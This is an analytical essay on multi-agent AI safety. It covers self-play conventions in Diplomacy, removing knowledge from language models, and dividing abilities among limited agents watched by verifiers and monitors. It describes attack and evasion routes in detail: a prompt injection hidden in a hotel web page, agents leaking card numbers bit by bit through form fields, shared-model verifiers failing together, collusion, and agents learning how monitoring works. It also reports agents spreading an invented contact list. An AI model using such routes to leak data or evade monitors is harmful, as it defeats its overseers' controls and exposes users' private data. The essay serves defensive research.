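In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, a Diplomacy agent, without any human games. On each turn, one network proposes promising orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA then searches these orders for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It plays its part of that equilibrium, and the results of many such games train both networks. Since a player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, DORA also tries small changes to its best candidates to find moves that the first network missed.

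DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games of a two-player version, France against Austria, after an adjustment for luck. It did not need information about how people play because, in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee does not extend to a seven-player game with shifting alliances.

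For the full game, the researchers played one agent against six copies of another. Two of the opponents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 of them (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). SearchBot combined networks trained on human games with a search that looked one turn ahead.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
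|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA dominated when most players were copies of itself, but a single copy playing against SearchBots got less than an equal share. It did better against DipNet, but DipNet is a weak opponent, against which SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same position. The matches between agents from the two training runs are the most informative because both agents had learned by the same method, without human games, and still played badly with each other.

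Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the way support works. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, because a support order does nothing unless it exactly matches the attack. Either choice works if everyone expects it. If two separately trained groups each settled ten such questions at random, with two equally good answers to each, they would agree on all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

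The six copies shut out the newcomer without exchanging a message. Hubinger had worried that agents trained together might cooperate only with one another. These results suggest that sharing habits an outsider does not know can be enough to cause this, even without any preference for their own kind.

### Anchoring self-play to human games

Agents that start from human play can still move away from it during self-play. The same researchers began self-play with networks trained on human games. Playing alone against six SearchBots, the resulting agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 training updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Scores were higher when the researchers kept the human-trained network unchanged and used it to propose orders throughout the training games. This version scored 36.3% after 50,000 updates but fell to 28.4% after 300,000.

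Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, made the anchor part of what their agent, Diplodocus, tries to achieve. Let π be a player's strategy, u(π) its expected reward given what the others do, and τ the strategy of a network that imitates human players. During training, each simulated player maximises

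u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ is the price of departing. Diplodocus solves this by repeated calculation. As the number of repetitions grows, the probability of choosing an action a becomes proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the average reward for that action.

Suppose people choose one order 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, but the rare order is slightly better, with a Q of 0.30 instead of 0.25. At λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the rare order less than 2% of the time. At λ = 0.01, it does so about 60% of the time, and at λ = 0.0001, practically always. When Diplodocus plans, it assumes that the other players have a range of λ values, so that some follow human habits closely and others depart from them more readily for a better move. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with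 λ = 0.0001, so it plays to win while expecting the others to behave roughly like people.

The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, with one agent and six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. With 50 games per agent, the standard errors were three to four percentage points, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best human players. A contractor also ended about 80 of the games too early. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than the standard errors, and Diplodocus also did far better than DORA in a separate test against other programs.

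Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for vindictiveness. When playing Turkey in one game, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another expert observed that DORA attacked too many players at once, apparently without considering that this would turn them against it.

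### Ignorance of people and unfamiliar conventions

DORA's mistakes support one part of the case against human models. An agent that cannot anticipate resentment will probably also be poor at manipulating people, although a game without conversation hardly tests this. But DORA still developed strong strategies without human data, and without that data nothing made the conventions of a group of DORA agents more like those that people use.

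The researchers trained a third agent in the tournament, BRBot, to do as well as possible against a network that imitates human players, without anchoring its own moves to human play. It averaged 23%, ten points more than DORA, so knowledge of human play probably helped it to beat people. Yet one expert found both agents very unlike human players, in different ways. Designers can therefore use human data for two separate purposes, to help an agent exploit people and to keep its own behaviour familiar. Diplodocus used it for both. A designer who withholds the data to prevent exploitation also loses its help in keeping the agent's behaviour familiar.

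This matters for oversight because people look for the forms of cooperation they know. An inspector familiar with how human cartels signal might overlook a signal that no person would have chosen. The Diplomacy scores are only indirect evidence of this danger. Outsiders could not play along with DORA's conventions, but an analyst with enough recorded games might still work them out.

More recent work on self-driving cars confirms that agents trained through self-play drift away from human behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents learned to drive effectively with and without human data. Without it, their choices moved steadily further from those of human drivers during training. Penalising agents for departing from a model trained on human driving kept their choices close to human ones. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence as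 one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because the resulting cars may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To reduce it, *SPACeR* rewards agents for driving that a separate reference model scores as human-like. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found signs of the same drift in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

The convention a group adopts may depend mainly on how easy it is to find. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a simple game with four possible conventions, some harder to discover by random exploration than others. Most agents trained by self-play ended up with the easy ones, and only a few found the hardest. This process does not favour conventions that people would recognise.

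Agents can become compatible with people without training on human data. For *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with agents that had trained alongside a variety of imperfect simulated partners. The agents adapted to different people and collided with them less often, though human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) cites a finding by Jha and colleagues that a single self-play agent coordinates better with unfamiliar partners if it trains in many different environments. In hide-and-seek, though, varied environments also led to more stages of strategy.

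These results qualify the case for human data, but they come from Overcooked, a much smaller game than Diplomacy. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that methods without human data had shown some success in simplified settings but had not been competitive with people in large ones. Such methods also train an agent to adapt to whoever it meets, so an agent that meets only other agents may still settle on conventions that people would not recognise.

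## Removing knowledge from language models

The agents that learned hide-and-seek and Diplomacy without human data had no knowledge of people to begin with. It is harder to keep such knowledge out of a language model, which learns from enormous collections of text written by people. Developers can filter a body of knowledge out of the text before training, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in parts they can delete. They can also try to erase the knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning.

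Most experiments with these methods concern hazardous science, or harmless topics that stand in for it, because developers mainly want to stop people from using models to make weapons. The results also matter for multi-agent systems, because proposals to withhold knowledge of people or other agents depend on whether developers can withhold knowledge at all.

To find out whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it, researchers usually train it further on the subject (fine-tuning) and measure how much text it needs to match an unrestricted model. A model that catches up after very little text probably still had most of the knowledge.

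### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They wanted some of the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts related to biological weapons that are fairly harmless in themselves. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the choice of documents.

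The filter began with a list of key terms that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. A milder version used the same rule in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

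A model can score 46% on the standard four-option test by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a stricter test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to fall.

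Filtering also held up better under fine-tuning than safeguards added after training, which can usually be undone within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this much training large in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected suitable text to be harder to get, since the documents and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

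The reason relearning was so slow is uncertain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the speed of relearning in these models can change even when their training data and behaviour stay the same, so slow relearning does not by itself prove that information is missing.

The filter gave no protection when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, and so did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made it hard for the models to use the abstract. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

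Filtering can also achieve much less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The filter removed a third of the model's margin above guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. Choosing the right documents proved difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial examples did not help as a second check on real documents, and the model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly when the researchers used it that way.

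A document may be harmless except for a sentence or two. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents. They therefore filtered single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and only slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology.

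The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier using their internal activity distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's activity. This is mildly encouraging for Garrabrant's idea of an alarm for thoughts about people, though medical words are much easier to detect than concealed reasoning.

AI companies use filtering but disclose little about it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of specialised biological models also filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals,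 plants and other organisms with complex cells.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering relies on labels, and in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents many labels will be wrong. Localisation makes those errors less harmful. The model trains on everything, but developers control which parameters learn from which text, so that knowledge of one subject collects in a part of the network that they can delete afterwards. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues tried an early version on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after they deleted the virology part and retrained the model on virology text, its predictions had worsened far more on hazardous biology than on general text.

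Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method in work connected with Anthropic. To remove biology, they reserved a few components in each layer of the network, 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depended on the label:

- On text labelled as biology, only the reserved components learned.
- On text labelled as something else, the researchers switched the reserved components off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
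- On unlabelled text, the whole network learned as usual.

After training, they set the reserved components to zero.

Unlabelled text on the forbidden subject does surprisingly little damage, because once the reserved components hold most of what the model knows about the subject, further text on it mainly changes those components. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. The rest of the network learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

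They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it needed to catch up with an unrestricted model.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well | 92 million tokens |
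| Localisation | 92 million tokens |

The effect of localisation lasted as long as that of the stricter filter, and the model kept more of what it had learned about neighbouring subjects. Localisation slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. However, the models were small, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with their knowledge.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further with a method called GRAM, which adds a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Since each module can be present or absent, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering did, and made it about as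 hard to restore. When the researchers withheld half the labels, GRAM did better than filtering.

In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size on the removed subject, but they were still better at it than smaller models. The 7,000-fold figure for medicine is also relative to an unfiltered model, so it should be read with the same caution. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models, and that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

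### Unlearning a finished model

Unlearning is attractive because developers do not have to train a new model from scratch. RMU, the unlearning method in the table, further trains a finished model to keep its internal activity the same on ordinary text but shift it towards a random pattern on forbidden text, so that the model has little usable information for responding to that text.

Unlearning makes a model much worse at a subject, but a little further training reverses the change. Immediately after unlearning with a method called RMU, models predicted medical text much worse than any of Rathi and Radford's filtered models. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed only about one thirteenth as much text to recover as the model trained without medical tokens. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal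 training does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which the knowledge returned unintentionally, after fine-tuning on harmless text only loosely related to the subject. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearned knowledge can also surface when a question requires several steps of reasoning.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It describes a way to read from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a fact. The readout scored 0.93 on a model that hid its knowledge unless the user gave a password. On another model, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after RMU, close to the 0.35 for items the model did not know. Unlearning may therefore do more than hide answers, but the speed of relearning suggests that something useful remains which the readout does not detect. The unlearning was also somewhat imprecise,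 since removing only cybersecurity knowledge lowered the score for biology from 0.91 to 0.68.

Suppression seems to last longer if it happens during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and, between the ordinary steps, took steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat worsened performance on other text, but the trade-off improved with model size.

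### Reconstructing a withheld fact

Removing every statement of a fact may still leave evidence of it elsewhere. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact from such evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction of well-known cities from a place called City 50337. No statement revealed that City 50337 was Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three such circles normally share only one point, so the statements identify the city when combined.

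After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing any of the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. It did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that it made the inference during training. An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning would not see such an inference.

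GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so more capable models may reconstruct more of what developers remove. But both were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task. The researchers also chose tasks that would demonstrate the effect, with about 5,000 statements for each hidden city. Evidence in filtered training data will rarely be so concentrated. In *Deep Ignorance*, any evidence the filter missed was not enough to raise the models' scores above chance on the stricter test.

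Later work found that models also draw conclusions about themselves from their training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another team's experiment, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as though it lived in that century. A filter that removes documents based on their subject would probably not remove a list of old bird names.

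*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can in practice develop unsafe abilities from text that a filter has approved. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that future models will work out whatever knowledge their developers removed.

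### One informed agent

None of these experiments removed psychology, social knowledge or knowledge of other AI systems and then measured how a group of models behaved. Chen and colleagues came closest by suggesting that developers filter out research papers on how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work. They thought this might make models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it, but did not test the idea.

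Social knowledge is probably harder to remove than hazardous science. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that a model learns from a small share of its documents. It has worked less well on general tendencies. Models trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. Novels, news reports and online arguments are full of examples of how people react to a price rise or a threat, and a habit of matching a rival's price is closer to a tendency than to a fact.

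A filter that works on every copy of one model still gives a group of agents little protection if another agent in the group has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information in the prompt that they had never learned, and messages from other agents also arrive in the prompt. An agent with an unfiltered model or a search tool could therefore inform all the others. The experiment tested only single models on multiple-choice questions. Messages can usually convey facts, though they may not convey a skill that takes long practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also names online retrieval as a limit on what changes to training can guarantee.

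O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same information directly, so the model would add little danger. This eases the concern about misuse by people, but not the concern about what the agents themselves will do with the information. Circuit breaking might help more, because it made the models worse at using information in the prompt. But its effect quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, and companies routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes.

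Removable modules could create the same problem within a single company. Suppose a company runs an agent with the virology module for a trusted laboratory, and a general assistant without the module. If the two can exchange messages, the assistant can get virology answers from the laboratory's agent. Agents may be able to pool abilities much as they pool facts.

Keeping information out of an agent's prompt works better than telling the agent to ignore what it has learned from others. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters who lacked some of the information in the prompt. When asked to begin by listing only what the character could perceive, the models often included speech that the character could not have heard. Rewriting the prompt to contain only what the character could observe reduced the influence of the forbidden facts on the open-weight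 models' replies from an average of 60.7 percentage points to zero. This requires a separate system that tracks what each character may know and prepares every prompt accordingly. The system would have to check every message if agents could write to one another freely.

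## Dividing abilities among many limited agents

Withholding knowledge from one agent does little if another agent in the group can supply it. Designers could instead accept that every ability will exist somewhere in the system, and divide the abilities so that no agent has all the ones needed to cause a particular harm. They would then check what the agents pass to one another.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes dividing abilities among many limited agents as a general way to build AI. In what it calls a bounded multi-agent system, a planner plans, a coder writes code, a verifier checks the outputs, and an executor acts within limited authority. It is a position paper that presents arguments and open problems but no experiments of its own.

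### Four kinds of limit

A bounded agent has a limit on at least one of these:

- information, or what it can see and remember;
- computation, or how much it can work out;
- authority, or what it may decide and approve;
- affordances, the actions open to it.

Authority differs from ability, since an agent may be able to draft a payment without having the authority to approve it. Firms already divide authority this way among their staff. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends extending the practice to agents, so that no agent can both start and approve an action with serious consequences.

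A limited agent can still be good at its job. Hyland and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is practically perfect at arithmetic and useless for proving theorems. They also compare two chess programs. Extra memory helps only the program that looks up positions in a stored table, and extra thinking time helps only the one that calculates ahead with a chess engine. A designer who wants to weaken a program therefore has to know what it relies on. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether anyone can restrict a single component, such as how far ahead an agent plans, without the agent compensating with other resources.

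### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

Their main example is an office assistant with access to private data, untrusted content and outside communication, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user.

Suppose a single assistant can read its user's mail, browse the web and send messages. The user asks it to find a hotel for a client's visit and send the client the details. The assistant reads the mail to learn the dates, then opens a hotel's web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's recent invoices. Because the assistant can both read the invoices and send them, the only safeguard is the model's own judgement about whether to follow the instruction.

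Hyland and colleagues would divide the work among three agents, with a verifier checking every transfer between them.

| Agent | What it does in the hotel example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Private-data agent | Reads the mail and passes on the dates | Web access and outside communication |
| Untrusted-content agent | Searches for hotels in a sandbox | Access to the mail |
| Communication agent | Sends the client only what the verifier has approved | Access to the mail and the web |

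The hidden instruction now reaches an agent that has no invoices and no way to send them. To succeed, the attack would have to pass through the search results to the private-data agent, and then get the invoices past the verifier into an outgoing message. The designers can log, delay or block each transfer.

The protection depends on the verifier failing on different messages from the agents it checks. If an agent obeys one hidden instruction in ten, and the verifier independently misses one bad message in ten, the attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If both run on the same model, and every instruction that fools the agent also fools the verifier, the attack succeeds once in ten attempts, as if there were no verifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two of the models both answered a question wrongly, they gave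 the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Hyland and colleagues therefore recommend varying the models, training data, prompts or sources of evidence.

The verifier also needs a rule for which information may leave the system. The rule is easy to write for a hotel's name and address, but much harder if the user asks for a summary of confidential negotiations to send to a partner, because a useful message and a leak would draw on the same material.

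### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

Dividing a system up makes each part easier to check. A verifier can confirm that a piece of code passes its tests without having to certify everything a general model might do. But someone still has to show that the parts are safe together. If P₁ to Pₙ are guarantees about the individual agents, and G is the property that the whole system should have, then in general

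P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G.

All the guarantees can hold while G fails. Altmann and colleagues described the same gap for specifications, and it also occurs here with agents that have passed every check.

Suppose the private-data agent is guaranteed never to send anything outside the company, and the communication agent is guaranteed never to open the mailbox. Both agents can keep these guarantees and private data can still leave the company, if the first agent passes an invoice to the second and the second sends it to a stranger.

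The designers could add P₃, that no message to the communication agent contains private data. G then follows if that agent has no other source of private data and nothing else in the system can send messages outside. But P₃ is much harder to check than P₁ or P₂, because the verifier has to recognise private data however an agent words it. The argument would also fail if the designers forgot about a shared calendar. Hyland and colleagues call for theorems that state when local guarantees survive delegation and combination. They concede that without such theorems, dividing a system into modules is only an engineering heuristic.

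Testing the assembled system is the practical alternative. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends starting in a sandbox with few agents and few possible actions, then adding complexity gradually. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, to see whether the system contains them or makes them worse. The number of combinations to test rises steeply with the number of agents. If each agent can be in ten relevant states, three agents have 1,000 combinations and ten agents have 10 billion. Each test also needs repeating because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Some failures appear only after many rounds of interaction.

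### Failed coordination and leaky interfaces

Hyland and colleagues concede four risks. The first is that the agents may fail to coordinate. Whoever divides up a task can leave out a necessary step or send work to the wrong specialist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study that traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination, including agents that withheld information or did not ask for clarification. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars that receive the same warning to slow down but interpret it differently.

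Limiting the information that agents share can make misunderstandings between them worse. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes a short written request to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The institute suggests a form with a field for every necessary detail, so that the booking agent asks about any field left empty. In the tightly controlled systems that firms described to the institute, a router agent typically hands over the entire original context, which makes misunderstandings unlikely. Systems designed to limit each agent's information lose this safeguard.

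The second risk is that agents may leak private information through the interface. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a test in which models summarising meetings did so in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit instructions not to. Forms reduce the opportunity to leak but don't remove it. If a form has a field with 16 permitted values, an agent that can choose freely among them conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits each time it fills in the form. A 16-digit card number contains at most about 53 bits (log₂ 10¹⁶), so 14 correctly completed forms could carry it to a reader who knows the code. The restriction could itself encourage such leaks, because agents whose communication is tightly limited may invent compact codes. Hyland and colleagues ask how to prevent this.

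The Gradient Institute describes a stronger remedy, in which the agents work with placeholders, such as "customer 17's address", instead of the data itself. A trusted program inserts the real value at the end if the agent has permission to output it. This protects names and numbers well, but an agent cannot reason about the contents of a placeholder.

Some interfaces between agents, such as shared folders, are easy to overlook. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it even though people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Using models from different companies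 did not stop the false belief from spreading through the shared folder.

### Collusion

Dividing abilities also depends on the agents not working together to defeat the division. Hyland and colleagues consider collusion especially serious among agents that share objectives, training data or conventions, and want monitors to examine patterns of communication as well as the content of messages. The self-play experiments suggest why checking content may not be enough, because separately trained groups of Diplomacy agents developed conventions that outsiders could not follow. Eric Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion include keeping the agents different from one another, which would also help keep a verifier independent.

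Tacit collusion between companies is a separate problem, and dividing abilities does little to prevent it. A seller could split its pricing agent into a forecaster, a price-setter and a checker that together could still follow the rule of permanent punishment. The split system could also keep every legitimate permission, including access to rivals' prices, which it needs to do its job.

### Recombination

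The fourth risk is that the agents recombine the divided abilities. They can do this through ordinary delegation, without any plan to evade the limits. For example, an agent without permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The Gradient Institute recommends passing on only part of an agent's authority with each delegated task and checking authority again at every sensitive action. This can stop an agent from borrowing authority, but an agent that needs only knowledge can still get it by asking another agent, whose answer looks like normal work.

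Limiting each ability separately can fail to prevent harm that comes from combining them. Suppose an agent's technical knowledge and its access to outside systems are each scored from 0 to 10, and the designers consider anything above 6 unsafe. One agent scores 5 for knowledge and 1 for access, and another scores 1 and 5. Each agent is within the limits, and so is the pair, whose best scores are 5 and 5. But if an attack requires a score of 4 in both, the two agents can carry it out together though neither could alone. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that limited amounts of several resources may be enough for harm. Designers would then need to know which combinations are dangerous, which takes much more information than a separate maximum for each ability.

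There is experimental evidence that combining models can defeat the safeguards on each one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that one pair of models produced deliberately vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Other pairs gained far less. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the results and another language model wrote the test problems, but the difference for the best pair is too large to dismiss. The models are now old, and a simulated attacker combined them deliberately, so the experiment shows that recombination works but not how often agents would do it unprompted.

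In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that apparently safe answers can still leak unsafe information. *AI safety is not a model property* concludes that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

A coordinating agent may recombine the divided abilities in the normal course of its work. If it needs access to every tool and all the information, it becomes the single all-powerful system that the division was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest using several coordinators that have narrow responsibilities and check one another, with a human making the decision where safety is at stake. However, a coordinator with a narrow view is less likely to notice that several harmless tasks add up to a harmful one. A monitor that sees everything could be given no power except to stop an action, but it would hold all the private data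 that the designers had tried to keep apart.

### Watching the ability of the whole group

Hyland and colleagues design the group to do what none of its members can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat the same possibility as a hazard. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability by itself. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the summary.

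On this view, limiting each agent may not limit what the group can do. A better way of assigning tasks could suddenly make a network much more capable, even if no agent had changed. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore measure the abilities of groups, looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork becomes generally intelligent.

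Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade services in a sandboxed market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that a sandbox may be sealed or permeable, and that a fully permeable one is in practice the same as letting agents take part in the human economy. They prefer a permeable sandbox with monitored gates, because agents that cannot affect the outside world have little economic value. They call the conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem, and warn that human approval at the gates may fail if requests arrive too fast for people to check.

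Inside the sandbox, firewalls would separate groups of agents with different functions. An agent that runs code, for example, could call an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This resembles the divided office assistant on a larger scale. If a group began to monopolise computing power, create new agents quickly or improve suddenly on test tasks, automated controls would quarantine it and limit its resources. In an emergency, the operators could disable tools for self-modification or slow down all communication.

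Tomašev and colleagues would also keep every agent from knowing how the market's monitoring and oversight work, so that agents could not exploit that knowledge. This has the same weakness that Christiano saw in hiding information about people. Agents could learn something about the monitoring by seeing which requests get through, and tell one another.

All these controls take time and money, and careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, also warns that safety certification could penalise participants who comply. The DeepMind framework is designed for a large future network. It requires its layers to fail independently, but nobody has shown that they would. The Gradient Institute found that in mid-2026 firms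 rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents, except for coding assistants that hand parts of a task to other agents.

### Who can impose the limits

The Gradient Institute's main addition is to ask who can apply each control. It distinguishes three settings by the rules that all interacting agents share.

| Setting | Who can control the group | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Errors and unexpected behaviour spread between its own agents |
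| Several organisations share a framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them | Interests differ, and nobody can inspect everyone's agents |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody centrally, though participants may adopt common standards | An agent may know nothing reliable about the others |

The divided office assistant belongs in the first setting, where one organisation can choose the agents, inspect every message and shut the whole system down. Hyland and colleagues also envisage systems whose parts belong to different owners. Split ownership would make it harder for any one party to seize control, but no single owner could test or stop the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues assume a market with enforceable rules, including a verified legal owner for every agent, so their proposal fits the second setting best.

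A company can leave the first setting without intending to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the group includes an agent that the company does not control. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents in such markets may be able to buy skills they lack from other agents. Dividing abilities among a company's agents would then restrict them only while they could not get the missing abilities elsewhere.

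## Keeping agents apart and uninformed about one another

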